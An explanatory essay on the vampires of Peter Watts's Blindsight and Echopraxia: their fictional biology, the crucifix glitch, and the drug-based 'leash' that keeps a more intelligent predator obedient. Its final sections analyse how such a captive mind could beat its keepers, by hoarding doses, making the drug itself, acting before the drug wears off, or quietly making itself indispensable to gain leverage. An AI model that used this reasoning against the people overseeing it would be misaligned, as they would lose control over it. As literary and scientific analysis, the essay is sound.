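# The vampires of Blindsight and Echopraxia: the crucifix glitch and human control of a superior predator

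## The two novels and their vampires

*Blindsight* (2006) and its companion *Echopraxia* (2014) are science fiction novels by the Canadian writer Peter Watts. Both take place late in the twenty-first century, after a drug company has brought back vampires, an extinct human subspecies that hunted people. Vampires are stronger and faster than ordinary humans, whom the novels call "baselines", and far better at seeing patterns, which is why they were brought back. They also have an inherited defect called the crucifix glitch, which causes seizures when right angles fill enough of their view. Their keepers control the drug that prevents the seizures and rely on this to keep a more intelligent predator obedient.

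Peter Watts, who created the vampires, lists in his *c.v.* a degree in marine biology and a 1991 doctorate from the University of British Columbia on how harbour seals haul out of the water. In the Locus interview *Peter Watts* (2008), he describes quitting a research job there in disgust after seeing his boss pass off experimental artefacts to the press as real data to protect the sponsors. Both experiences influenced how he wrote the vampires. Their bodies have adaptations found in seals and hibernating mammals, and the scientist who promotes them for the drug company is as casual about bad news as a sponsor might be.

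### *Blindsight* and its narrator

In Watts's *Blindsight*, 65,536 alien probes appear over the Earth in an even grid in February 2082 and burn up together, apparently after photographing the planet. The only lead is a radio signal from a distant comet. Governments rush three waves of ships towards it, and only the third, a single ship named *Theseus*, has a crew. The comet destroys itself while they hibernate, and *Theseus* diverts to a dark body ten times as heavy as Jupiter, more than half a light year from Earth. Rorschach, an alien vessel some thirty kilometres across and still growing, orbits it. A voice from Rorschach greets the ship by name, in English, and advises the crew to stay away. They go in anyway, keeping their trips short because of the radiation, and capture two of the creatures inside. These "scramblers" are far more intelligent than people but apparently not conscious.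 Fighting breaks out, and one man leaves for Earth in an escape craft to tell the story before *Theseus* uses its antimatter to destroy both Rorschach and itself.

The commander of the mission is a vampire, Jukka Sarasti. His crew includes the biologist Isaac Szpindel, the linguist Susan James, who shares her brain with three other personalities, and Major Amanda Bates, a soldier who commands armed robots called grunts. An artificial intelligence runs the ship and speaks only to Sarasti. He calls it the Captain, and the others now do too. Each human specialist has a replacement asleep in the next row of pods, but Sarasti has none. Szpindel's replacement is Robert Cunningham, who takes over as biologist.

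The man in the escape craft is Siri Keeton, the narrator. He had severe epilepsy as a child, which surgeons treated by removing half his brain. Afterwards he no longer felt what other children felt, so he watched them, worked out the rules and copied their behaviour. His only friend, Robert Paglino, told him that the real Siri had died in the operation. As an adult he uses this detachment in his job as a synthesist, translating the work of minds too specialised or too heavily altered for their employers to follow. He claims to do this without understanding the content, by reading posture, pauses and twitches and simplifying the patterns. On *Theseus* he observes the crew and reports on them to Mission Control, so Szpindel calls him "commissar", only partly as a joke.

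Nearly everything a reader learns about Sarasti comes through Siri, whose one professional skill is reading people, but who admits on first meeting Sarasti that he finds him hard to read. Siri tells the story years later, blind and alone in his spacecraft, and closes it by doubting whether there is "such a thing as a reliable narrator". Cunningham had told him that a zombie, meaning a person with no inner experience, would be good at faking it, and Siri can't rule out being a zombie himself. The SF Encyclopedia's *Watts, Peter* also notes a suggestion in the sequel, *Echopraxia*, that Siri's whole narrative may be an alien fabrication meant to manipulate whoever hears it. His account is still useful, but what Sarasti did is better evidence than what Siri says Sarasti meant by it.

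### *Echopraxia*

The second novel begins on Earth, fourteen years after the probes according to SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides. A captive vampire named Valerie breaks out of a research facility. According to the Kirkus review of *Echopraxia*, she then goes after the Bicamerals, a sect of scientist-monks in the Oregon desert who link their brains into a single mind. Daniel Brüks, a field biologist, is camping nearby, in hiding after somebody used his research to commit a mass murder. Unlike nearly everyone around him, he has no enhancements. He is caught up in the fight, and the monks take him aboard their ship, the *Crown of Thorns*. The Publishers Weekly review of *Echopraxia* describes their mission as an investigation of possible transmissions from the lost *Theseus*. Colonel Jim Moore, Siri's father, comes too, as does Valerie, with a bodyguard of soldiers whose self-awareness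 has been switched off. The ship goes to Icarus, the station near the Sun that powers the Earth and used to fuel *Theseus*, and the travellers find something alien already living there.

Brüks has a biologist's knowledge of vampires, but it helps him little. In *Worst Date Ever*, an excerpt that Watts posted on his blog before publication, Valerie orders Brüks to set her broken forearm, finds the result crooked, and breaks the bone again so that he can retry. He never manages to look her in the eye.

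### How one mutation made a predator

Watts explains the vampires' biology twice. In the endnotes to *Blindsight*, he writes in his own voice and cites real journals. The longer account, *Vampire Domestication*, is a mock conference talk by a scientist from FizerPharm, the fictional company that revived the vampires after an accident with a gene therapy. The speaker shares Watts's name but has a product to launch, so the endnotes are the better source where the two accounts conflict.

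In the notes, vampires split from the human line between 800,000 and 500,000 years ago, but the FizerPharm speaker says between 500,000 and 400,000. Watts has since stood by the older range. When geneticists reported an unknown human lineage from a finger bone in southern Siberia, he quoted the novel's figure in a blog post, *Sarasti Lives*, and called it "a lucky guess". In both versions, a few vampires survived until roughly the beginning of recorded history.

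The split started with an inversion, in which a stretch of the X chromosome broke off and reattached backwards. Genes in that region code for protocadherins, proteins that help build the brain and nervous system in the embryo. Because these proteins act so early, small changes in them have large effects on later development. The speaker says the inversion caused a burst of variation, which gave natural selection much more to work with than usual, and that no single mutation produced a vampire in one step.

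One of the side effects was that vampires could no longer make a particular protocadherin, a protein they needed. It occurs only in humans and their closest relatives, so vampires had to eat them to get it. Watts uses this to explain why such a capable hunter did not live on zebras, but it is the weakest part of the biology. The gene for the protein is on the Y chromosome, which women do not have, so, as a commenter under *Sarasti Lives* pointed out, the original vampires would all have to be male and would gain nothing from eating women. Although the company left the glitch in place, it repaired this pathway, which Szpindel tells Siri was no trouble, so revived vampires do not have to eat people.

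The speaker explains why needing human flesh was a problem for vampires. It takes ten kilograms of grass to make a kilogram of cow, ten kilograms of cow to make a kilogram of human, and ten kilograms of human to make a kilogram of vampire. A prey species therefore has to outproduce its predator by at least ten to one, or the predator will exhaust its food supply and go extinct. Rabbits can do this for foxes, but humans could not do it for vampires, who were about our size, burned energy at about our rate and bred at least as fast as we did.

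Vampires avoided exhausting their prey by going dormant for decades at a time, drying out until they looked like corpses, which is the source of the "undead" in folklore. They relied on a hibernation hormone also found in bears and squirrels and a compound that keeps the heart muscle strong while it is idle. A sleeping vampire ate next to nothing, so the human population had a generation or more to recover. The speaker adds that people also had time to forget, since someone who had never met a vampire, and whose parents hadn't either, had little reason to believe a grandmother's stories. But people would forget only if the vampires all slept at the same time, and the speaker concedes that such solitary animals were unlikely to arrange that.

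The speaker weakens his ten-to-one argument later in the same talk without noticing. He says that vampires could have met most of their dietary needs from other animals, and could perhaps have taken the protein from blood without killing anyone. If so, they needed far fewer people than his arithmetic implies, and much less sleep. Dormancy does explain their bodies well. Even when awake, vampires keep their blood pooled in the core, as a diving seal does, which makes their skin white. The skin flushes when they are about to feed. Brüks sees this happen while he is working on Valerie's arm, and he takes it to mean that she has started to hunt. Dormancy is useful to the baselines as well. Everyone aboard *Theseus* carries a few of Sarasti's genes, because ordinary humans cannot sleep through a five-year voyage and wake up again.

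Hunting close relatives also shaped the vampires' character. A predator that empathized with its prey would starve, so vampires have no empathy, and the speaker cheerfully describes them as clinical sociopaths. They dislike each other's company because prey was scarce and other vampires were the most dangerous competitors for it. FizerPharm's marketing department once hoped to sell teams of vampires to solve the world's problems, but gave up after seeing what happened when two of them shared a room.

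### What makes them cleverer

The model for vampire intelligence is the savant, the rare person, often autistic, who can name the weekday of any date or recognise enormous prime numbers on sight. The speaker explains that anyone can tell there are two or three marbles without counting. Most people have to count twenty, but a savant does not. Savants see the answer whole, the way everyone sees three marbles, rather than doing the same calculation faster. A human savant can do this in one or two narrow fields, but vampires can do it in practically every field that involves logic or pattern. Watts calls them omnisavants.

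Paglino, by now a brain scientist, gives Siri another example. A Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent box. The eye can take either of two faces as the front one, and the picture flips between the two readings as one looks at it. No human can see both at once. A vampire can. Paglino takes this as a sign of something much more general, an ability to hold several incompatible views of the world together and compare them directly, where a human has to try one, drop it and try the next. The speaker claims on the same grounds that vampires find quantum physics intuitive, cats both dead and alive included. (Paglino, it should be said, has never met a vampire, and the speaker is selling them. But Sarasti's behaviour bears them out. He finds Rorschach, which is invisible, from a slight wrongness in the paths of the rocks falling past it.)

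The two accounts give opposite reasons for this talent. The FizerPharm speaker says vampires have better-connected brains. The bundle of fibres joining the two hemispheres is twenty per cent larger than ours, and the hemispheres exchange information faster. In the endnotes, Watts calls vampire grey matter "underconnected". With too little wiring between regions, each has to become self-contained and extremely good at its own job, an idea he takes from research on autism. The accounts could be reconciled if vampires had a thick cable between the hemispheres and sparse wiring within each, and the speaker himself reports one badly isolated region in the brain of the company's first patient, but Watts never reconciles them. The underconnected version fits the savants better, since it explains why a brain might gain such abilities by losing something. The accounts also differ on whether the crossed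 wiring behind the crucifix glitch contributes to the gift for patterns, which matters for controlling vampires. The speaker says it does. The endnotes trace both the glitch and the gift to the same original mutation, but attribute only the glitch to crossed wiring.

### Why bring them back

Siri gives the underlying reason when he explains his own trade. Research has gone past what human brains can follow, and, he says, "We have such need of intellects greater than our own." By his account, attempts to build them have produced hybrids that are as brilliant as savants and as hard to talk to, and computers that have redesigned themselves until their messages read like dementia. When such a machine produces an answer, nobody can check it. Siri is talking about minds in general, and vampires are one attempt to meet the need. According to Tor Publishing Group's description of *Echopraxia*, they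 "solve problems intractable to baseline humans".

The FizerPharm speaker argues that vampires are preferable to machines because humans design computers, so any computer will share the blind spots of the human mind, however many are wired together. Vampires evolved, and their way of thinking is independent of ours. The argument has some merit, since a second opinion is worth more when it comes from a different kind of mind. It is less persuasive by 2082, because the ship that carries Sarasti can run itself. It also gives the buyer a reason to worry, since a mind without human blind spots may not share human purposes either. Humans use the glitch and the drug to manage that risk.

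The crew of *Theseus* have mostly accepted being commanded by a vampire. When one of James's personalities asks what genius thought of putting a vampire in charge, Szpindel asks whether she would like to be the one giving Sarasti orders. Later, Sarasti turns the ship straight towards Rorschach without consulting anyone. Another of James's personalities suggests caution, since Rorschach is thirty kilometres wide and invisible, but the ship keeps its course. Szpindel shrugs and says, "We could second-guess vampires, we wouldn't need vampires, eh?"

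## How the crucifix glitch works

Watts said in an interview with John Knych, who runs an online book club, that he thought of the glitch while sitting on a panel about vampires at a convention in Edmonton, around the turn of the millennium. He had nothing to say about vampires, but he had been reading *The Cerebral Symphony*, a book on the brain by the neurobiologist William Calvin. He had learned from it that some cells in the visual system fire only for lines at a particular angle. One set fires for horizontal lines and another for vertical ones, and the brain builds its picture of the world out of such pieces. Watts wondered what would happen if a mutation made the two sets interfere with each other, and he spent about ninety seconds explaining the idea to the panel.

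In the novels, a vampire's brain cells that respond to vertical lines are cross-connected with those that respond to horizontal lines. When a vertical line meets a horizontal one, both sets fire and each drives the other harder. If the lines fill enough of the vampire's view, the activity overloads the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes sight, and the vampire convulses.

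Watts does not explain why a vertical line on its own is safe. If the vertical cells could set off the horizontal cells unaided, any tree trunk would start the loop. The crossed connections must therefore be too weak to fire a resting cell, but strong enough to make an active cell fire faster. Suppose a cross gives each set an input of 1, and each set also receives a fraction g of the other's activity. Activity in both sets then settles at 1/(1 − g). At g = 0.5 this is twice what the input alone would produce, and at g = 0.9 it is ten times as much. At g = 1 the activity never settles. A bigger cross brings more cells into the loop. If each cell then receives more excitation from the other set, g rises with the size of the cross, which would explain why a vampire can look at a small one.

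Watts's FizerPharm speaker says the crossed wiring is in the retina and only the overload happens in the cortex, but Watts's endnotes to *Blindsight* put the crossed wiring itself in the cortex. The endnotes are closer to real anatomy. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond most strongly to lines at one angle. Rabbits and mice have some of these cells in the retina, but in cats and people most retinal cells respond to spots of light and dark, and the strong preference for one angle appears only in the cortex.

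### Thirty degrees

The endnotes say only that the lines must cover a "sufficiently large arc" of the visual field. The speaker gives a figure, more than thirty degrees, which is roughly the width of three fists held side by side at arm's length. An object of width w at distance d, seen straight on, takes up an angle of

θ = 2·arctan(w/2d).

When θ is thirty degrees, d = w/(2·tan 15°), or about 1.87w. A cross is therefore dangerous to any vampire closer to it than about twice its width.

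| Object | Width | Fills thirty degrees at |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-held crucifix | 0.3 m | 0.56 m |
| Large cross or quartered window | 1 m | 1.9 m |
| Wall of a small house | 6 m | 11 m |
| Office façade | 30 m | 56 m |
| City block | 100 m | 187 m |

The crucifix used in films would be poor protection, because it works only at less than arm's length, against an animal that, according to the speaker, could take a speck out of someone's eye before they could blink. Buildings protect people much better. A vampire with its eyes open could come no closer than two metres to a hut with a metre-wide cross-frame in its window. It would be worse off indoors. From one side of a room four metres square, the opposite wall takes up 53 degrees, so the beams and corners of an ordinary room exceed the limit from almost anywhere. The speaker suggests that this is the origin of the legend that vampires need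 an invitation. A vampire could enter a house only with its eyes shut, which would be foolish unless the people inside meant it no harm.

Houses would not have protected farmers in their fields. Watts does not deal with this directly, but the rest of his vampire biology suggests an answer. Vampires hunt at night, and their pupils adjust slowly, so bright light dazzles them. By the time a vampire could see properly, its prey had gone indoors. In the endnotes, this was enough to wipe out the subspecies soon after recorded history began. The speaker suggests in a footnote that the end of the vampires may have allowed the human population to grow rapidly about ten thousand years ago. These dates are hard to reconcile, since writing is only about five thousand years old and he has vampires surviving until then. The footnote's claim is plausible only if vampires had been declining for several thousand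 years before they disappeared.

The formula does not specify whether a single cross must fill the thirty degrees or whether smaller crosses can fill them together. If it must be a single cross, a window 1.5 metres wide is dangerous only within about 2.8 metres, and a vampire could walk comfortably down the middle of a city street. If small crosses add up, the whole façade counts, even though each window spans only a degree and a half when seen from 56 metres. Watts must mean that they add up, because his speaker says that a vampire's reaction to an office building, with its repeating window frames, is "not a pretty sight". According to the endnotes, the glitch also requires only that both sets of cells fire across a wide arc.

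On that reading, nowhere in a city is safe for a vampire. Across a street twenty metres wide, a thirty-metre façade takes up 74 degrees. To keep 56 metres away from the buildings on both sides, a vampire would need an open space more than 110 metres across, and the façades around it would merge into one far wider than thirty metres. The revived vampires can live among buildings only because the company gives them antiEuclideans.

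The wiring also leaves vampires a way around the glitch, which neither account mentions. The cells respond to lines that are vertical or horizontal in the eye, so a vampire who tilted its head forty-five degrees would see an upright cross as an X, which should excite neither set very much. The speaker's phrase "right angles" is therefore a little imprecise, because a right angle rotated by forty-five degrees ought to be harmless. Tilting its head might get a vampire through a door, but it would be hard to rely on in a street, where floors, walls and traffic line up differently with every glance.

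### How a fatal defect could spread

Vampires with the crucifix glitch convulse at the sight of right angles, such as those of a doorway. Watts explains that natural selection did not remove the trait because right angles are rare in nature, and for several hundred thousand years there were no doorways. A vampire with the glitch therefore did as well as one without it. In the endnotes he says that the trait then spread to every vampire by genetic drift.

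Drift is the effect of chance on inheritance. Parents pass on one of their two copies of each gene at random, and some animals happen to leave more offspring than others, so the share of a population carrying a given variant rises and falls. This stops only when the variant has disappeared or every animal has it, which geneticists call fixation. A population of N breeding animals has 2N copies of each gene, and eventually every copy will descend from just one of them. If the variant makes no difference to survival, each copy is equally likely to be that one, so a new mutation has a 1/(2N) chance of becoming fixed. A mutation that becomes fixed takes about 4N generations on average to do so.

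Suppose there were 500 breeding vampires. A new glitch would have one chance in a thousand, and would need about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years at 25 years to a generation. On either of Watts's dates for the split there was plenty of time for that, even if decades of sleep made the generations several times longer. With 5,000 vampires the chance falls to one in ten thousand and the time rises to half a million years, which is about as long as the subspecies lasted. So the explanation depends on vampires being very rare, and Watts says they were, because they sat at the top of the food chain. (If the glitch lies on the X chromosome, like the mutation that started the vampire line, the numbers improve slightly. Males carry only one X, so 500 vampires have 750 copies between them, and the time drops to about 1,500 generations.)

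Any particular harmless mutation has only a one in a thousand chance of spreading through the whole population. But such mutations arise all the time, and over hundreds of thousands of years a few of them do spread that far. On this account, the vampires were unlucky that the mutation behind the crucifix glitch was one of them.

The speaker has a better explanation. Since he ties the glitch to the gift for patterns, selection would have favoured the two together. The difference this makes is very large. The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the chance that a single new mutation spreads to a whole population when each copy of it changes an animal's expected number of offspring by a fraction s:

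chance = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

As s approaches zero, the formula gives 1/2N again. If sharper pattern vision gave vampires five per cent more offspring, s would be 0.05, and the gene's chance of spreading through a whole population of 500 would be about one in ten instead of one in a thousand. It would also spread faster, taking roughly (2/s)·ln(2N) generations, which here is about 280, or 7,000 years.

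Linkage also explains why the vampires did not lose the glitch once people started building. The speaker says vampires never completely stopped interbreeding with humans, so ordinary wiring was always available. If the glitch were a separate defect, a child of mixed parents could have inherited the gift without it, and such vampires should have taken over within a few thousand years. If one piece of wiring produces both, any vampire who lost the glitch also lost the gift and was slow-witted compared with its relatives. A new mutation was unlikely to repair the fault. Even if one gene copy in 100,000 mutated the right way in each generation, which is a generous rate for a repair, a population of 500 would produce one such mutation every 2,500 years and would probably lose it again by chance.

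Watts chose an inversion, a type of mutation that fits the speaker's account surprisingly well. When a chromosome carrying an inversion pairs with a normal one, any exchange within the inverted stretch usually produces broken chromosomes that do not survive. The genes in that stretch are therefore inherited together as long as both versions remain in the population. Siri blames the vampires' extinction on "one stupid linked mutation", which is closer to the speaker's account than to the drift in the endnotes. But the speaker puts the crossed wiring in the eye, where it would hardly make anyone better at prime numbers, as it at least might in the cortex, where the brain puts shapes together.

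### Real seizures, stripes and crosses

Some people do have seizures when they look at patterns. *Visually sensitive seizures* (Fisher, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) reports that flashing light, patterns or changes of colour can provoke a seizure in up to one person in 4,000. *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress*, a review by Hibbard, Allen and colleagues (2026), describes the worst patterns as evenly spaced, high-contrast stripes, with about three pairs of light and dark stripes per degree of the visual field. On a page held 40 centimetres away, each stripe would be a little over a millimetre wide.

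The size of the pattern matters too, as it does for vampires. Hibbard and colleagues report that the risk rises in step with the area of visual cortex that the stripes activate. The review *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures* describes a 1979 experiment in which Arnold Wilkins and colleagues tested eight photosensitive patients. Television affected more of them the closer they sat, and a small set was less provoking than a large one at the same distance. So Watts was right to make the danger depend on the angle an object fills, rather than on the object itself. His sharp limit is less realistic, because the risk in patients climbs steadily. The centre of our view also takes up far more cortex than the edges, so thirty degrees straight ahead ought to be much worse than thirty degrees off to one side.

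Watts's vampires differ from humans in how their brains respond to crosses. The review *Applications of dynamic gratings in neuro-ophthalmic disorders* reports that stripes provoke more seizures than checkerboards, and that the direction of the stripes makes no difference. A checkerboard is full of right angles, so under Watts's mechanism it should provoke more seizures than stripes. The comparison isn't a perfect test, because the strongest repeating components of a checkerboard run along its diagonals.

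Wang, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Superimposed gratings induce diverse response patterns of gamma oscillations*, tested something much closer to a vampire seeing a cross. They put electrodes into the visual cortex of five anaesthetised cats and showed them drifting stripes in one direction, stripes at right angles to those, or both sets superimposed. The patterns were 38 degrees across, larger than the size needed to trigger the glitch in vampires. The researchers tested all 49 combinations of seven contrast levels for each set of stripes. They measured the firing of the cells and gamma oscillations, a fast rhythm in the brain's electrical activity that striped patterns drive strongly. At most sites the second set of stripes suppressed the response to the first. Wang and colleagues modelled this as the activity of surrounding cells scaling down each cell's response.

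Recordings from people suggest the same. In *An image-computable model for the stimulus selectivity of gamma oscillations*, Hermes and colleagues used electrodes inside the skull and found a narrow gamma rhythm only when subjects looked at gratings, although other measures of brain activity rose for many kinds of image. Foster and Bartoli (2022), in *Aligning evidence for the genesis of visual gamma oscillations*, discuss an experiment in which even small breaks in a regular pattern greatly weakened the rhythm. A gamma rhythm is not a seizure, and a weak one does not mean that the cortex is quiet. Still, the ordinary visual system seems to respond most strongly to long unbroken stripes, and less strongly when other stripes cross them.

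None of this rules out the glitch, because vampires do not have ordinary visual systems. It does show what the mutation would have to do. Where the two sets of cells normally damp each other, the vampire's must excite each other. That is a bigger change than a few crossed wires, but its direction is plausible. Hibbard and colleagues describe a computer model of the visual cortex in which weakening the inhibitory connections between cells made uncomfortable patterns more uncomfortable still. They also note that researchers have proposed weaker inhibition as a cause of the sensory sensitivity common in autism, the condition on which Watts based his vampires' gifts. (The chemical evidence is mixed. One recent study measured the brain's main inhibitory and excitatory transmitters and found no clear link with discomfort.)

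Research supports what Watts says about office buildings better than what he says about crosses. Wilkins and colleagues, in work that Hibbard and colleagues review, compared pictures of apartment buildings from different decades with scenes from nature, where contrast falls off in a regular way as detail gets finer. Over the past century the buildings moved steadily further from this natural pattern. In a related study, pictures of buildings closer to the pattern were more comfortable to look at and caused a smaller rise in blood supply to the visual cortex. Hibbard and colleagues explain the discomfort much as Watts explains the glitch, as the result of a visual system that evolved for natural scenes and now has to deal with streets. In *Visually-provoked seizures*, an expert consensus for the Epilepsy Foundation, Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) warn architects that some striped patterns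 can provoke seizures, and advise designers of games and films to avoid stripes of about one to eight cycles per degree.

On the thirty-metre façade, seen from 56 metres, stripes in that range would repeat every 12 centimetres to one metre. Cladding, louvres or blinds could easily have that spacing. They would be more dangerous to a real patient than window frames three metres apart, which make only a third of a cycle per degree at that distance.

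### Trees

The explanation for how the glitch spread depends on right angles being rare in nature, which readers have doubted from the start. In the comments on Joshua V. Scher's essay *Credible Creatures in Space* (2015), one reader asks about trees on a plain, and another counts half a dozen right angles in the bare branches outside an office window. A ten-metre tree exceeds the thirty-degree limit when seen from closer than about nineteen metres. On a savannah, where such trees stand against a flat horizon, vampires would have walked past them every night.

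Horizontal and vertical lines are common in nature. In wide natural views, according to Hibbard and colleagues, contrast is strongest in those two directions and weakest along the diagonals, and people find diagonal stripes more uncomfortable than vertical ones. But this doesn't measure how often the lines cross, and Watts's explanation needs only the crossings to be rare. The tolerance of orientation cells makes his explanation harder to defend. Each cell responds best to one angle but also responds to angles close to it, so a slightly crooked trunk would still activate cells tuned to vertical lines.

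Other commenters defend him. One says that *Echopraxia* deals with the tree on the horizon, and finds its explanation plausible enough. Another points out that a dangerous cross has to be large, upright to the viewer and perhaps clear of other clutter, and that vampires may feel uneasy before they have a seizure, which would let them look away in time. Watts's own account supports this, since FizerPharm's first patient started avoiding the display some days before it killed him. A vampire would lose very little by learning not to look at certain trees.

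Even a small loss, however, would make his drift explanation very unlikely. Suppose that, because of trees, vampires with the glitch had one per cent fewer offspring. By Kimura's formula, in a population of 500 vampires and with no compensating benefit, the chance of the glitch spreading by drift falls from one in a thousand to about one in 24 billion. If the same wiring also brought the five per cent gain from better pattern vision, vampires with the glitch would still be four per cent ahead, and the chance of it spreading would be about one in thirteen.

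## The company's plan to keep vampires under control

FizerPharm removed the vampires' need for human flesh but left the crucifix glitch in place. In *Vampire Domestication*, Watts's mock conference talk, a company scientist argues that the glitch makes vampires safe to own.

Watts first gave the talk in 2005, as a guest of honour at Ad Astra, a science fiction convention in Toronto. He later recorded a version with slides, and in July 2006 he added an illustrated transcript. In the interview with John Knych, Watts says he had planned a natural history of vampires, modelled on a 1980s coffee-table book about gnomes, but his agent and his publisher both hated the idea. He used the biology instead for a slide show by a "sociopathic pharmaceutical scientist" with vampires to sell. Boing Boing (2005) ran a tip from a reader who praised the talk as a satire of drug-company conferences and recommended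 looking for the corporate slogans in the corners of the slides. Somebody in the industry wrote to ask Watts which company he worked for, because he had captured the attitude so exactly.

The talk's science is more careful than a joke needs. *Vampire science* (2006), a Freethought Blogs post that linked to the talk, found surprisingly accurate information about evolution among the silliness. The speaker is much less reliable about people, both his patients and the vampires' keepers.

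### Donnie Maass and death row

The speaker begins with Donnie Maass, a nine-year-old autistic savant from New York who can calculate six-digit prime numbers in his head. FizerPharm tries to cure his autism with a virus that rewrites some of his genes. Eight weeks later his skin is as white as a vampire's, his eyes reflect light like a cat's, and he sleeps by day. Photographs of mutilated bodies affect him no more than landscapes do. The company wants to follow up with brain scans, but his parents withdraw their permission after a technician leaves the photographs running during visiting hours. Donnie also becomes cleverer. He can suddenly name the weekday of any date, and he takes to calculus. By about the eleventh week he is refusing to cooperate and sometimes turns violent.

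The staff have often tested Donnie with a display of several pictures. In his last days he tries to avoid it. They blame his bad temper, strap him to a chair or bed, pin his eyes open and make him watch, and he dies in convulsions. The borders between the pictures formed crosses, which set off the glitch. The speaker won't call the treatment a failure, since it did cure Donnie's autism. When his parents refuse to give up the body, the company gets a court order to seize it, but the parents have already cremated him.

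From the autopsy, the company concludes that its virus woke dormant genes that many people carry. It needs more people to study, but several Canadian funders, including a shopping mall's wellness foundation, turn it down because the experiments would break what the speaker calls "so-called 'ethical standards'". Texas gives it access to death row, on condition that the research uses no foetal tissue and does nothing to spread knowledge of contraception or evolution. The project is entirely about human evolution, but the speaker thinks it meets the condition because the company will keep its results secret until it has the patents.

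A proper experiment also needs a control group of ordinary people. Hardly anyone volunteers, so the company again turns to the Texas prisons, where many convicts show no sign of sociopathy and quite a few have committed no crime. The speaker considers them ideal because they have lived in the same conditions as the real sociopaths. Finding out which protein vampires need from human flesh then kills so many inmates that the company, he says, "basically used up death row that year". Amnesty International, unaware of this, praises Texas for going two months without an execution.

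By the end of this research, the company can turn living prisoners into something close to the extinct vampires. It also has a drug to keep them alive indoors.

### The argument for the leash

The speaker raises the main objection himself. Vampires may be able to solve our problems, but they evolved to eat us, so why would they help? Watts gives him an answer that comes down to five steps:

1. Modern surroundings are full of right angles, which give an untreated vampire seizures.
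2. Only antiEuclideans, the company's patented drug, prevent the seizures.
3. Without the drug, a vampire will die.
4. Vampires are intelligent enough to understand this.
5. So vampires will serve the company, because that is in their own interest.

The speaker calls this a "very short and unbreakable leash".

The plan has three advantages if each step works. It doesn't depend on vampires being kind or grateful, so it could work on a creature with no conscience. It also makes escape much less attractive, because a vampire that escapes into a city risks seizures from the right angles around it as the drug slowly leaves its blood. And the keepers don't need much skill or strength to enforce their orders, since they only have to stop supplying the drug.

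### Living without the drug

The company's weakest claim is that a vampire will die without the drug. Vampires lived without it for several hundred thousand years, in places that had no buildings. One that reached a forest before its last dose wore off would be better off than its ancestors, because the company has cured its dependence on human flesh and it could live on deer. It would need the drug only to live among people, though having to stay away from towns is a serious loss for a creature that presumably wants to do more than survive.

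A seizure is not necessarily fatal, even in a city. The company's evidence that seizures kill comes from Donnie, whom the staff had prevented from looking away. The speaker says that the Texas subjects went into convulsions "at the drop of a hat" until the company found its drug, so at least some of them must have survived long enough to receive it. This helps the company in one way, because if a missed dose usually causes a seizure and not death, the keepers can punish a vampire without losing it.

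A vampire might also make the drug itself. The speaker is pleased that FizerPharm has already patented the molecule, but a patent requires the inventor to describe the invention well enough for another skilled person to make it, and the patent office publishes that description. For about twenty years, the inventor can sue anyone who copies the invention. That would deter other drug companies, but it seems less likely to deter a vampire who is good at chemistry. Vampires can also sleep for decades, so one could wait until the patent expired and anyone was free to sell the drug.

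A vampire could also avoid seizures without drugs. The glitch depends on the image that reaches the eye, and a keeper can't control every lens and mirror. A Dove prism is a block of glass that rotates an image by twice the angle the prism is turned. Goggles with these prisms set at 22.5 degrees would tilt upright crosses by 45 degrees, which ought to make them harmless. The view would be narrow and probably sickening, and staircases might become dangerous. A headset that filmed the surroundings and rounded off the corners in the image would work better, but a vampire could put up with the goggles if it saw well enough to leave the building.

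By the time of *Blindsight*, Jukka Sarasti, the captive vampire who commands *Theseus*, injects the drug into his own throat. His employers are half a light year away and could not withhold a dose. According to Siri, the ship's fabrication plant can build anything from cutlery to cockpits. Siri never says whether it makes antiEuclideans, but no supply ship is coming, so Sarasti must have either a large stock aboard or a means of making more. He is still vulnerable, because anyone on the ship who can tamper with his injector has more power over him than the company does.

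### Acting before it wears off

The drug also removes the protection that the glitch used to give people. A window divided into four panes kept vampires away from a hut because the vampires had nothing to suppress their seizures. FizerPharm has to suppress the seizures to get any work out of a vampire, and the treated vampire can then walk through any door in the building. The glitch protects the keepers only after the drug has worn off, which may be too late.

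The company could shorten the delay by giving smaller doses, but only up to a point. Suppose a dose raises the drug in a vampire's blood to c times the least amount that prevents seizures, and the body clears half of what is left every h hours. The protection then lasts

t = h·log₂(c)

hours. If h is six and c is eight, that is eighteen hours. Halving the dose takes only six hours off it. To cut the time to a single hour, the keepers would have to stay just twelve per cent above the minimum and top the vampire up every hour, day and night. A nurse who came ten minutes late might find it convulsing on the floor. No customer would buy a vampire on those terms, and the company wants to sell them. A longer-lasting dose is more practical, but it gives a disloyal vampire most of a day to act, and even an hour is a long time for an animal with those reflexes.

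A vampire could also hoard doses. If it hid one in ten, it would have a week's supply after ten weeks of daily treatment. Hoarding would be easy with pills or a self-injector, but harder if a nurse gave the injections.

Vampires are supposed to see that escape isn't worth the risk. Suppose a vampire values life in captivity at S and life in freedom at F, and a failed escape means death, which counts as zero. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the vampire should try to escape once p is greater than S/F. If captivity is worth half as much as freedom, the chance of success has to be above 50%, but if it is worth a tenth as much, anything above 10% is enough.

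The drug lowers p, and if it lowers it enough, the speaker is right. But he ignores S, which the company could raise by treating vampires well. The first vampires were prisoners sentenced to death, whom the company then used for experiments, so they can't have valued staying very highly. The speaker also counts on intelligence to make vampires obedient, but it makes them better than their keepers at finding a plan with good odds.

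### When the keeper needs the captive

A threat also depends on whether the person making it is willing to carry it out. FizerPharm brings vampires back for what a Strange Horizons review of *Echopraxia* calls their "predatory intellects", and it loses the use of a vampire's intellect when it withholds the drug. The company should therefore do so only when letting the vampire disobey would do more harm than the vampire's future work is worth. As the work gets more valuable, the vampire can get away with more.

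A clever vampire would see that the company depends on its work and would make sure this continued. It might leave a solution half finished, or design a system that only it knew how to repair. It could do either without refusing an order or threatening anyone.

Siri has something like this in mind when he first passes Sarasti on the ship and senses a killer. He doesn't know whether Sarasti has ever killed anyone, but he imagines asking him whether "the folks who hold your leash agree to look the other way" in return for saving the world. He also imagines telling him that, from the day they took him out of the vat, "you knew you had leverage". Siri is only guessing, but the guess is reasonable because Sarasti is the one crew member with no replacement, so punishing him would leave the mission without its commander.

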